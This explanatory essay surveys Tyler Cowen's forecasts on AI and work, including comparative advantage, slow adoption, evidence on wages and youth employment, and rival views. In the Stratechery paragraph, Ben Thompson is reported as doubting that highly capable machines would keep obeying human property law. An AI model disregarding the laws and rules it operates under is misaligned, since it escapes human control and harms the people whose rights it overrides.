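# Tyler Cowen on which jobs and earnings survive advanced AI

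## Who gains and who loses in "Average Is Over" (2013)

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who has argued since 2013 about who will still earn good money once machines do much of the thinking that employers used to pay for. He holds a chair at George Mason University in Virginia and heads the Mercatus Center, a research institute there, according to Athenaeum Review's profile *Tyler Cowen*. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and his columns have appeared in Bloomberg and The Free Press. His book *Average Is Over* is still his fullest statement on work and pay.

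The distinction between complements and substitutes is central to the book. Workers and skills are complements if they become more valuable as machines get better or cheaper, and substitutes if they lose value because machines can do the same thing. When every phone could give directions, taxi drivers who had spent years memorizing a city's streets lost an advantage, but the ability to drive became more useful because a newcomer who could drive could now find any address. One person can have both kinds of skill, so Cowen is simplifying when he sorts whole people into two groups, as he mostly does.

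### From cheap machine intelligence to a thin middle

Cowen starts from the growing ability of machines, whether called AI, software or smartphones, to replace intelligent human labor. His examples in 2013 were Siri, driverless cars in Nevada, and a startup's program that wrote up ball games and company reports. He expected the advance to continue because processing power kept growing and because software, unlike medicine, needs few permissions to reach the market. He also based his forecast on globalization and the widening gap between dynamic sectors and stagnant ones such as schools and air travel, which makes it harder to test than a forecast based on AI alone.

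Cowen next applies ordinary price theory. If machines make many things cheaper, the gains go to whoever owns what is still scarce. Farnam Street's *Average Is Over*, a digest of the book, reproduces his list of what is scarce: good land and natural resources, intellectual property, and "quality labor with unique skills". Unskilled labor was plentiful because more countries had joined the world economy. Plain savings were also plentiful, and at the time they earned nothing after inflation. On this reasoning, a person can be as good at a job as ten years earlier and earn less because the skill is no longer scarce.

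Software also lets employers see more clearly who produces what. Cowen expected them to measure workers with "a sometimes oppressive precision", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?*. The Economist noted in its review that ratings would expose mediocre doctors, as well as patients who skip their medicines. A firm that can tell its best workers from its mediocre ones has less reason to pay them alike. Cowen calls the result "hyper-meritocracy".

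Cowen expects the middle of the job market to thin out. In his reading, employers shed many mid-level workers in the slump of 2008 and 2009 and discovered that they could manage without them. He calls such people "zero marginal product" workers, according to Michael Barone's review in The Washington Examiner, meaning that output stays the same when they leave. Charles Murray, in *The Smart Set* (Claremont Review of Books), gives the example of an airline reservation agent, whom a better Siri could replace, while electricians and surgeons would keep their jobs for a long time. Job losses would therefore be concentrated in the middle rather than rising steadily toward the bottom. Brookings figures made this persuasive in 2013. Mid-wage occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the jobs lost in the downturn, and low-wage jobs for 73 percent of those added since. But a deep recession with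 a weak recovery might produce similar figures even if software played no part, and a few years of data could hardly separate the two explanations.

### The top, the people who serve it, and the rest

The book's best-known number comes from its last chapter, where Cowen imagines a world in which "say, 10 to 15 percent of the citizenry is extremely wealthy". The word "say" shows that he is guessing, but reviewers presented the figure with more certainty. The Washington Examiner, for example, put "hyperproductive" people at about 15 percent of the population.

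The winners include people who work well with intelligent machines and people who manage or market those workers. Few of them need to be programmers. Cowen's examples include someone who understands which internet ads connect with viewers, or which shape and color will sell a phone. According to Gene Callahan's review for the Kirk Center, Cowen cites a US Air Force figure that keeping one Predator drone in the air for a day takes about 168 workers. Cowen thought a worker who adds even slightly to the value of a major technology would probably earn well.

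Cowen ranked marketing above engineering, calling it "the seminal sector for our future economy", in a passage that Lui excerpts in *Marketing as the sector of the future*. This follows from the argument about scarcity, because when goods are cheap to make, sellers compete for the attention of people with money, whose time is limited. Cowen told The Week, in *Which job skills will be most important in the future?*, that many workers would become "like preachers", trying to get others to listen, give or simply work. His prediction relied on computers still being bad at psychology, which was a safer premise in 2013 than it is now.

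People who sell personal services, meaning work done for a customer and usually in the customer's presence, rank below the top earners. Commoncog's *Average is Over*, a fairly unfriendly summary, lists coaches, therapists, beauticians and cleaners. These workers have rich customers, and no firm can move their work overseas. According to Law & Liberty's *Tyler Cowen's Vision of a More Perfect Meritocracy*, they do well, though less well than the people they serve. Callahan adds carpenters, tilers and chefs, and he thinks Cowen should have told bored C students that they would do better to learn a trade than to scrape through a second-tier college.

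Everyone else faces "stagnant or maybe even falling wages in dollar terms", along with plenty of cheap entertainment and education. In the passage that Murray quotes, Cowen says many of these people "will live quite well" if they have the discipline to use what technology gives away, and that "others will fall by the wayside". Some summaries go well beyond that passage and have this majority earning little or nothing and living in shantytowns. Cowen told NPR to expect a thinner middle class. Apt. 11D's *The thinning of the middle class* (2013) includes more of that interview, where he describes a large bohemian class with upper-middle-class culture, lower-middle-class income and few savings. He also predicted more outright poverty, including people without reliable public services. Murray supposed that those left by the wayside could easily be a quarter of the population.

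Cowen thought conscientiousness, the habit of doing what one has agreed to do, would decide much of who gains and who loses. In a long chain of production, one careless worker can spoil everybody's output, so such a worker may not be worth hiring at any wage. In care work, nobody can stand over a nurse's assistant to check that they wash their hands. And because free courses are available online, how much people learn depends on their willingness to use them. He expected the importance of conscientiousness to help women gain on men. This argument fits poorly with the one about measurement, though. Employers care about character most where they cannot observe the work, and the hand-washing example depends on software being unable to monitor what the assistant does.

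### Freestyle chess as a model for work

In freestyle chess, competitors may use any help available. In practice, they run several engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and propose moves, and choose among the suggestions. Cowen, who once played at master level, built much of the book around freestyle chess. His main example, quoted in New Savanna (2022), is a team called ZackS that beat a Russian grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2,600, who also had engines. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1,685 and 1,395, who would not be strong players even at a local club.

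In an interview that Farnam Street reprints, Cowen says the best chess teams run two or three programs, look for positions where the programs give different answers, and examine those positions more closely. Very strong players did worse than one might expect because they could not resist overruling the machine. Cowen applies the same lesson to medicine. A patient might come to prefer a modest doctor, who knows when to defer to the software's diagnosis, over the one with the best grades.

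The evidence for the partnership was already mixed. Kenneth Regan, a computer-chess expert whose data Cowen used, reworked the numbers in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* around the time the book came out. He compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone, using a newer engine to rate the moves rather than counting wins. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the newer engine's top-rated move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on average error per move.

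Cowen did not expect the partnership between people and machines to last. In the stages The Daily Beast quotes from him, the machine at first adds hardly anything, and then experts fill its gaps. Later the operators need to understand the program well but the field only a little, and in the end "the humans aren't needed much at all". Two months after the book's publication, he suggested in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) that chess might be reaching that last stage. A person could still steer an engine's search, manage its clock, set an opening trap for the opponent's program, or spot disagreements between programs. Better engines made most of these advantages harder to exploit. Spotting disagreements remained useful longest, although the person had to look ever deeper to find one that mattered.

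Whether a person could improve on the engine also depended on how much time the players had. The enthusiasts whose discussion Cowen was following thought a person still helped at one day per move. Some of them believed people no longer helped at ninety minutes per game, although the best teams had still beaten engines at that speed around 2008. At a minute or less per game, people had added nothing for some time. Cowen then imagined someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans and adds real value for thirteen years, though doing so gets a little harder each year, until one day that value disappears.

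The human partner had the best chance of surviving in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. When he won a North American event in 1996, he had nine more wins than losses. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. Edwards thinks people's main hope is to maneuver slowly toward a goal too distant for the engine to find. He tried this against Sergey Osipov and spent 37 moves inducing one pawn advance. Forcing the next would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules, so he changed plans, but the game was still drawn. According to the chess blog 200 Open Games (2023), a person with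 an engine might be very slightly stronger than the engine alone, but a real contest between the humans is futile.

Draws do not prove that the human adds nothing. A better test would pit a champion with their full setup against an unmodified engine, with a novice entering its moves. Still, any remaining human contribution is small. The online writer Gwern has attacked Cowen for the comparison. In a comment preserved by avturchin in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern says that the era of the human-engine team lasted barely a decade and that presenting it as the future of work fostered complacency. This criticism seems about half fair. Cowen's book does include the final stage, but many readers took away the more cheerful middle of the story. Farnam Street's list of lessons, for example, opens with the claim that human-computer teams are the best teams.

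Chess shows that a skill can complement a machine for a while and then stop doing so as the machine improves. An employer has reason to pay for the difference between what the team produces and what the machine would produce alone. Suppose a program scores 40 on a task alone and 70 with a skilled partner, so the partner adds 30. A later version scores 90 alone and 92 with the same partner, so the team does better than before but the partner adds only 2. With the next version, the partner's corrections introduce as many mistakes as they remove, so the partner adds nothing, even though their skill has not changed. Less able partners reach this point sooner, and everyone reaches it sooner on fast tasks than on slow ones. The advice to "learn to work with the machines" is therefore useful only for a limited time, which depends on how quickly the machines improve.

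### What happened to wages

Cowen's forecast implies a widening gap between the top and everyone else, with flat or falling pay for most. The opposite happened for low-wage Americans in the decade after publication. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew studied the period after the pandemic shutdowns and found that pay rose fastest at the bottom. They estimate that this reversed about a third of the four-decade growth in the gap between workers near the top and bottom of the wage distribution. The extra pay that goes with a college degree also shrank. They attribute much of the change to a tight labor market in which young workers without degrees could quit for better-paying employers.

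The narrowing is limited as evidence because it concerns wages, while much of the income of the very rich comes from what they own. It also seems to have stopped. By 2025, wages were growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter, according to the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker. Most of the period also predates capable language models. The record is therefore strong evidence against the book as a description of the years after 2013, but weaker evidence against it as a forecast of what strong AI will do.

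Experiments with AI assistants provide more direct evidence, and the early ones found that AI narrowed the gap between workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained around 30 percent, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers on professional writing tasks. As with the taxi newcomer with a phone, and in a way ZackS, technology helped people with modest knowledge of a field catch up with experts.

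Weaker workers may produce more without earning more. By Cowen's reasoning about scarcity, a skill that software gives to everyone no longer earns extra pay, so wages in the occupation could fall even as its weakest workers improve.

Later studies suggest that the leveling depends on the task. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average benefit. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 percent, and those doing badly got worse by about 8 percent. Support agents receive suggested replies to customers' questions, but the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Their task was much closer to what Cowen admired in freestyle teams. All of these studies tested assistants that advise a person, so they provide evidence about the middle stages of his chess story but little about the last one.

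### What reviewers disputed

Matthew Yglesias, in Slate's *Average Is Over—if We Want It to Be* (2013), thought the forecast was really about politics. Cowen's previous book had blamed stagnant middle incomes on slow technological progress, and now he expected them to stay stagnant under fast progress. Yglesias also found reforms in the book that would spread the gains, including looser zoning, wage subsidies and more open immigration. Cowen was pessimistic because he doubted that American politics would deliver them. The wage compression after 2020 supports Yglesias's view, since a tight labor market raised low pay without any decline in automation.

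In *Wealth, Not Robots, Makes Us Lazy*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson attributes most of Cowen's trends to rising wealth, because people who no longer fear hunger work less hard and those who stay driven stand out. Hanson also denies that measurement is getting easier. Anyone could see who had done what when a handful of people made a video game, but nobody can now that hundreds work on one. If that is right, the hyper-meritocracy loses its main mechanism, though conscientiousness would matter even more.

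Others doubted that talent would rise as freely as Cowen hoped. Brookings cited social networks and the physical separation of rich and poor as obstacles. Barone expected able people to marry each other and have able children, so most people at the top would have started there. Cowen had also predicted political calm, partly because the population is aging and some very unequal past societies were stable. The Economist replied that medieval peasants could not vote, and that an unhappy modern electorate would be open to demagogues.

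William Galston objected on moral grounds, saying that Cowen's picture might fill readers with "justified revulsion" (quoted by Kling in *Three Axes Meets Average is Over*). That is a reason not to accept such a future, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Cowen himself had conceded that a hyper-meritocracy is "not necessarily a good and just way" to run an economy.

In Sana's 2026 interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen says *Average Is Over* more or less predicted the AI revolution, which arrived "maybe five years sooner" than he had expected. Early access to GPT-4 convinced him within minutes, and he recalls thinking back to the history of chess and deciding that day to change how he worked. He still rejects predictions of mass unemployment, according to the headline of Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*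 (2026). But he now thinks the most likely losers are consultants and law partners, whom a reader in 2013 would have placed near the top.

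## Why Cowen expects no mass unemployment

Cowen expects AI to change most jobs, but he doesn't expect mass unemployment, meaning a lasting state in which a large share of people who want paid work cannot find it. "Absolutely not," he told Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2026). In a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he predicted that many jobs would still require people and that total leisure would rise. His case has three premises, of which the third matters most: people keep a comparative advantage in something, producing more goods creates the income that buys them, and institutions adopt AI slowly enough for jobs to change along the way.

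### Comparative advantage secures work, but not a good wage

Joel Hellermark, who interviewed Cowen for Sana, asked him why a company would still need its many back-office workers. Cowen said regulation was part of the answer but "most of it is just comparative advantage". A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other output to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else is better at everything. Cowen expects AI to start a great many new projects, with people doing the parts that machines are relatively worst at.

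Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 reports or 20 care visits, with a robot making the visits. A person can produce one report or one visit in an hour. The machine is far better at both, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to make one visit, while the person could write only one. If the person makes a visit instead of writing a report, the economy loses that report, but the machine has one fewer visit to make and can write five more reports, a net gain of four. The person should therefore specialize in visits, and there is work for them however good the machine is.

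A person's wage can fall as computing gets cheaper, even if their skill and comparative advantage stay the same. If computing costs 400 dollars an hour, a machine visit costs 20 dollars, and a customer who doesn't mind whether a person or a machine visits won't pay a person more than that. If computing falls to 40 dollars an hour, the machine visit costs 2 dollars, and that is the most a person can charge.

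The drop from 20 dollars to 2 per visit overstates the worker's loss, because the price of a report also falls, from 4 dollars to 40 cents, so one visit still buys five reports. But the worker can afford less land, less energy and less of anything else that AI does not make cheaper. A room that rents for 600 dollars a month used to take 30 visits to pay for and now takes 300.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo finds the same ceiling in a general model, where wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, meaning the value of what that computing could have produced elsewhere. Wages therefore depend heavily on how scarce computing remains. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the tenfold drop in the example takes less than a year.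 But computing is still finite, and Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of more efficient ones. A care visit also needs a robot body. Cowen's forecast is explicitly for a world without universal humanoid robots, where the ceiling on a carer's wage would be much higher than the price of computing suggests.

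But comparative advantage keeps people employed only if wages are free to fall. An employer can't legally offer 2 dollars an hour where the minimum wage is higher. Even where the offer is legal, people may turn it down. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out that workers leave the labor force when benefits or free time are worth more to them than the wage. A large enough fall in the value of labor could therefore leave people without jobs.

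### Barnett's argument about subsistence

Matthew Barnett has pushed the wage problem furthest. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones. He then uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here L is labor, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, and machines that can do any job count as more L.

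How much machines lower wages depends on what else grows, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose labor's exponent, a, is 0.6 and capital's, b, is 0.4. If machines multiply the workforce by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60 percent. If factories and railways also grow tenfold, the wage doesn't change. But if production also depends on land, which nobody can make more of, with an exponent of 0.1, and b is 0.3 instead, tenfold growth in both labor and capital cuts the wage by about a fifth unless technology improves by about a quarter.

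Barnett thinks technology could well win this race for many years, but he expects it to lose eventually because innovation has physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce. In an economy of human workers, wages below subsistence would shrink the workforce until pay recovered. Machines can keep working as long as their pay covers their running costs, so that floor would disappear. He guesses the chance of wages below human subsistence is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He also addresses comparative advantage, and his answer agrees with the worked example. Both sides gain from trade, but the wage can still be too low to buy food.

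Cowen would dispute the first step of Barnett's argument. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) describes AI as "some of each" of more labor, more capital and better technology. If AI behaves mostly like capital, K grows and wages rise, as they did after the arrival of power looms and railways. This is a good reply as long as the machines leave something important for people to do. Barnett's definition of AGI rules that out, so the two of them are partly discussing different technologies. The long-run half of Barnett's argument is also hard to use, because it depends on limits to innovation that he himself thinks are far off.

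Cowen and Barnett are closer on living standards. Barnett's claim is about wages, not welfare. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to leave most people much better off, because people also receive income from sources such as investments. Cowen's claim that nearly everyone who wants a job will have one is compatible with Barnett's claim that hardly anybody could live on the pay.

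### Say's law and who gets the income

Roberts raised a common fear with Cowen, that if half the population loses its jobs, nobody will be able to buy what the machines make and demand will collapse. Cowen answered with a version of Say's law ("sales law" in the EconTalk transcript). Making and selling goods pays income to everyone involved, which they can spend on the goods. If some goods don't sell, their prices fall until they do. Cowen considered one exception, Keynes's scenario in which people hoard their income as cash, but found it implausible in an economy full of new things that people want.

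Cowen's use of Say's law seems right as an answer to the fear of a general glut, at least outside a slump. But the law concerns total income, not who receives it. A company could sell 100 million dollars' worth of goods, pay 5 million in wages and leave 95 million for its owners, who spend it on land, more computing and each other's products. Every good would find a buyer, but workers would receive very little of the money. Say's law alone therefore doesn't get Cowen from "more goods and services" to the claim that it is hard for most people to end up worse off.

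Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that income could move to owners in this way. In their account, labor and capital have historically needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so adding hammers lowers the return on hammers and raises the value of hands. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent. Once robots can supply the hands, a shortage of labor no longer limits the return on extra capital, and capital's share rises toward 100 percent. People's incomes would then depend almost entirely on what they own, and ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and in 2022 as many as 42 percent held no stocks.

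The essay also makes a point in Cowen's favor. As long as even a few important goods still need human labor, demand for that labor could soar, and labor's share of income might rise. The collapse comes only when people are no longer a bottleneck.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the claims that labor's share goes to zero and that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only remedy for extreme inequality. Wages can rise even as labor's share falls toward zero. If total output grew a hundredfold while total wages doubled, labor's share would drop from, say, 60 percent to 1.2 percent, but workers would earn twice as much. Whether they felt richer would depend on the price of land, as in the care example.

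Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, has broader doubts, which Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* (2026) summarizes. He argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have what they need and it hardly matters who owns the robots. That assumes the owners share, or that everything people need becomes nearly free. He also doubts that machines this capable would go on obeying human property law, which may be true but should not reassure workers. As historical evidence, he notes that farming fell from 81 percent of US employment in 1810 to 1 percent today while people found other work, but they could do so because tractors couldn't do that work. Thompson argues that even if machines can, buyers will still prefer that humans do some of it.

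### Slow adoption

In his third premise, Cowen expects AI to raise US growth from about 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, though he calls the extra half point "very much a guess". After 30 years, the economy would be 81 percent larger at 2 percent growth and 110 percent larger at 2.5 percent, so AI would make it about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. According to Lichtenberg, Cowen thinks the extra growth would make the US national debt manageable. Still, few people would notice the difference from one year to the next.

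Cowen arrives at this modest figure by looking at the users of AI rather than at AI itself. He puts 40 to 50 percent of US GDP in sectors that will be very slow to adjust, chiefly government, higher education, nonprofits and the worst parts of health care. Their share tends to grow, because fast-improving sectors make their own products cheaper and people spend a larger part of their income on everything else. Economists call this the Baumol-Bowen cost disease. Human bottlenecks, the steps that still need a person, also limit how fast AI can change a whole process. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicines would depend on how quickly regulators could approve them. The stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you", as Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

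Cowen compares AI to electricity, which took up to 40 years to spread properly through the American economy. He expects AI to spread faster, but still to take more than a year or two. He also points to the years between 1995 and 1998, when better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a percentage point. His own figure seems to come from that episode, which is evidence that a half-point gain is possible but doesn't rule out a larger one. Cowen grants that AI is much better than the software of 1995, but says the quality of the technology isn't what holds growth back.

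Hellermark objected that this assumes a person at some step of every process. He said that agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, remove that step, and gave call centers as an example. Cowen agreed that call centers would be "much more fully automated in less than ten years", but said they are a small part of the economy. He expected progress to "creep along sector by sector", often only as new companies displace old ones. He said it is hard to tell a 40-year-old employee to relearn their whole job, and compared employers' reluctance to do so with their reluctance to cut pay.

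The answer works for call centers but less well for office work in general. One capable agent could enter accounting, insurance claims and legal research in the same year, because these jobs use similar skills and the same software. A new company also has no 40-year-old employees to persuade. Cowen says it can take a generation for startups to replace incumbents. That was a reasonable estimate when startups had to hire and train people to grow, but with agents they might not have to.

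So far, the evidence on payoffs supports Cowen's view. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, but the gains are small. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a spring 2026 Banque de France survey in which two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains. When Hellermark expressed surprise in the Sana interview that AI hardly showed up in economy-wide data, Cowen said this was partly because workers keep the time they save. Someone who finishes a four-hour memo in ten minutes takes the rest of the time as leisure, which the statistics don't measure.

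Much of Cowen's forecast for jobs follows from his forecast for growth. If productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster, firms need about 0.5% fewer workers each year to produce the same output. In a US workforce of roughly 160 million, that is about 800,000 jobs a year. The American economy already ends about 4.8 million jobs a month and creates about 5 million, according to figures from Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok in Lichtenberg's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), so it could absorb the losses Cowen's forecast implies without much trouble. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, which would require adoption many times faster than Cowen expects. Their disagreement is therefore largely about speed. But slow adoption protects jobs only until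 adoption is complete, and after that Cowen's argument rests on his first two premises alone.

### Employment up to 2026

The best American data come from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent. They found no sign of widespread displacement.

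Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mainly complements the worker.

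Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to attribute this divergence to AI. Some of it began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, the number of jobs fell while base pay hardly changed, which is in some tension with Cowen's first premise. In the textbook version of comparative advantage, young workers would have accepted lower pay and kept their jobs.

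The French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues similarly report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Their study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This suggests that the labor market has become harder to enter but has changed little for people already in it.

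The Canadian evidence points less clearly to AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a bachelor's degree. Many graduates do AI-exposed office work, so one would not expect weaker growth among non-graduates if AI were the main cause. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote the Statistics Canada study, mention the recovery from the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States as other possible explanations.

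All this counts against predictions that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all of a job. In a talk titled *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. Until then, people do the steps that machines can't, and better machines make those steps more valuable. On that view, employment should be steady in 2026 whether or not a collapse is coming, so steady employment can't show whether Korinek or Cowen is right.

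### Unemployment or a three-day week

Cowen expects some of the gains to come as free time. Tabarrok makes the case more fully in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). If AI removed 40 percent of all working hours, the result could be 40 percent unemployment or a three-day week for everyone instead of a five-day one. Total hours would be the same in both cases, but the unemployment would be a catastrophe, while most people would like the shorter week. He adds that Americans' working hours have already fallen this way, from nearly 3,000 a year per worker in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment. The share of a lifetime spent at work fell from about 30 percent to 10 percent.

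The comparison is useful, but hours are not so easy to share out. If the missing work is legal research and the remaining work is nursing, a nurse can't simply hand two days a week to a former lawyer. Employers can also fill the saved time with more work. A technology chief at the data company Dun & Bradstreet told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth done. Cowen expects the leisure to arrive late, probably as a longer retirement rather than a shorter week, and at 64 he doubts he will see it. For now, he thinks AI gives people reasons to work harder.

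Pay is the larger difficulty. Hourly wages rose after 1870 as hours fell, so people could afford to work less. In the care example the hourly wage falls, so someone who moves to a three-day week earns less than three-fifths of their old paycheck. Tabarrok suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" in the form of extra holidays, but people would still need income for those days. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, warns against confusing a fall in what employers will pay for work with a change in how people value their other options. Statistics on hours alone can't distinguish the two, but wages help. People who work less while their hourly pay rises are probably choosing leisure, as they did in the twentieth century, whereas a fall in both hours and hourly pay means that employers have less demand for their work.

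## Jobs that still need a person to do them

Comparative advantage leaves people with some work to do but doesn't determine which work. Cowen gave examples in the Sana interview. Without universal humanoid robots, he said, most things still happen through human bodies, so people have to do the physical tasks. People also have to persuade others, accept legal liability and deal with politics. He called these "a bare minimum" and then added inspiring and motivating people.

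A job may still go to a person because machines can't do it, because law or politics keeps machines out, or because buyers prefer a person. Most of what Cowen says about charisma and persuasion rests on buyers' preferences. The more ordinary jobs he names survive mainly because of technical limits or rules. Better engineering can remove a technical limit, while a rule lasts until a legislature or a court changes it.

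### Experiments, data, medicine and energy

Cowen expects AI to produce far more ideas than anyone can check by simulation. In his Free Press column *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, Cowen (2026) therefore advises readers to become testers of things like battery designs, teaching methods or ways to conserve wildlife. He told Sana that running experiments could employ "literally millions of humans", most of them without PhDs. He doubts that simulation will cover most sciences in the next 20 or 30 years.

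The number of testing jobs depends on how many ideas reach the testing stage. Suppose a field has 100 ideas a year to test and 100 people testing them. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, the field could use 1,000 testers. But if simulation can rule out nine in ten of those ideas before testing, the field still needs only 100 testers. If robots then take over half the work, it needs 50.

This forecast is probably weakest on laboratory bench work. Cowen writes that robots are "very far from taking over our labs", though he expects them to automate particular functions. By 2023, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley was already mixing and heating inorganic powders around the clock with little human help. But a trial of a new teaching method still needs a school, and a drug trial needs patients. In his DeepMind talk, Cowen counted experimental subjects ("humans as guinea pigs") among future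 workers. He expects regulators to insist on human trials even when people mostly trust the simulation.

Cowen argues that a better model can infer more from each new fact, so supplying facts will pay better. Most of the world's records have never gone into a model, and his examples are company files, historical archives, referee reports on failed papers and accounts of lab procedures. At DeepMind he said that gathering, grading and organizing data could become the largest sector after health care, even with good humanoid robots. That seems too high, because a valuable record enriches its owner, while the person who scans it may earn very little. Many company files are also already digital, and models can't learn from them because the owners won't release them. Cowen suggests something like compulsory licensing, which would let anyone use the material for a fixed fee. Passing such a law would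 take lawyers and politicians, but software could then copy the files.

In the column, Cowen says it would not surprise him if health care grew from slightly under 20 percent of the US economy to over 30 percent in several decades. In the Sana interview, he said the sector, or whatever it turns into, could reach 30 to 40 percent, and he thought "health care" might no longer be the right name for it. In both, he reasons that AI will suggest many drugs, treatments and devices, most of which won't work, and that someone will have to test them, explain them to patients, persuade regulators and take legal responsibility.

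An industry can take a larger share of spending without adding jobs. If the economy grows 2.5 percent a year for 30 years, as Cowen expects, and health care's share rises from 20 to 30 percent, spending on it slightly more than triples. Employment would hardly grow if AI let each worker deliver three times as much. Cowen thinks the number of jobs will rise despite a lot of automation. He may well be right, because it is hard to make a nurse work three times as fast, but the spending forecast alone isn't enough to show it.

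The argument for energy jobs is the simplest, since AI needs computing and computing needs power. Cowen recommends grid work, field maintenance, building new energy systems and regulatory affairs. If AI also improves batteries, solar power becomes more useful and someone has to install panels on roofs. But construction jobs depend on how fast the grid grows rather than its size. If utilities build ten plants a year for a decade and then stop, the builders lose their jobs even though the country uses more power than ever.

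He also names elder care, where he thinks robots might help but people will still need "a human touch". Another job he suggests is teaching other countries to adopt AI, which he calls imperialism in a value-neutral sense. He expects demand for Americans, and probably Britons, because AI will change their countries early. The Peruvian clients he imagines want a version of AI that lets them keep certain things as they are, rather than the best possible AI, and a person who will listen to their concerns and reassure them. Much of this demand would shrink as other countries caught up.

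### What robots can't do yet

The physical jobs are safe only while general-purpose robots are clumsy or expensive. In May 2026 Cowen wrote that robots could not run most experiments "at least not anytime soon". By July he was making a weaker claim, telling DeepMind that one could debate when good humanoid robots would come.

Robots built for one job are much further along. Waymo's taxis drive through American cities without drivers, yet a February post on Marginal Revolution (2026) pointed to a new service job, closing the cars' doors. This is physical work left for people, as one would expect from Cowen's list. But closing a door takes a few seconds, far less than the hours of driving the car has replaced, and a motor on the door would eliminate the job.

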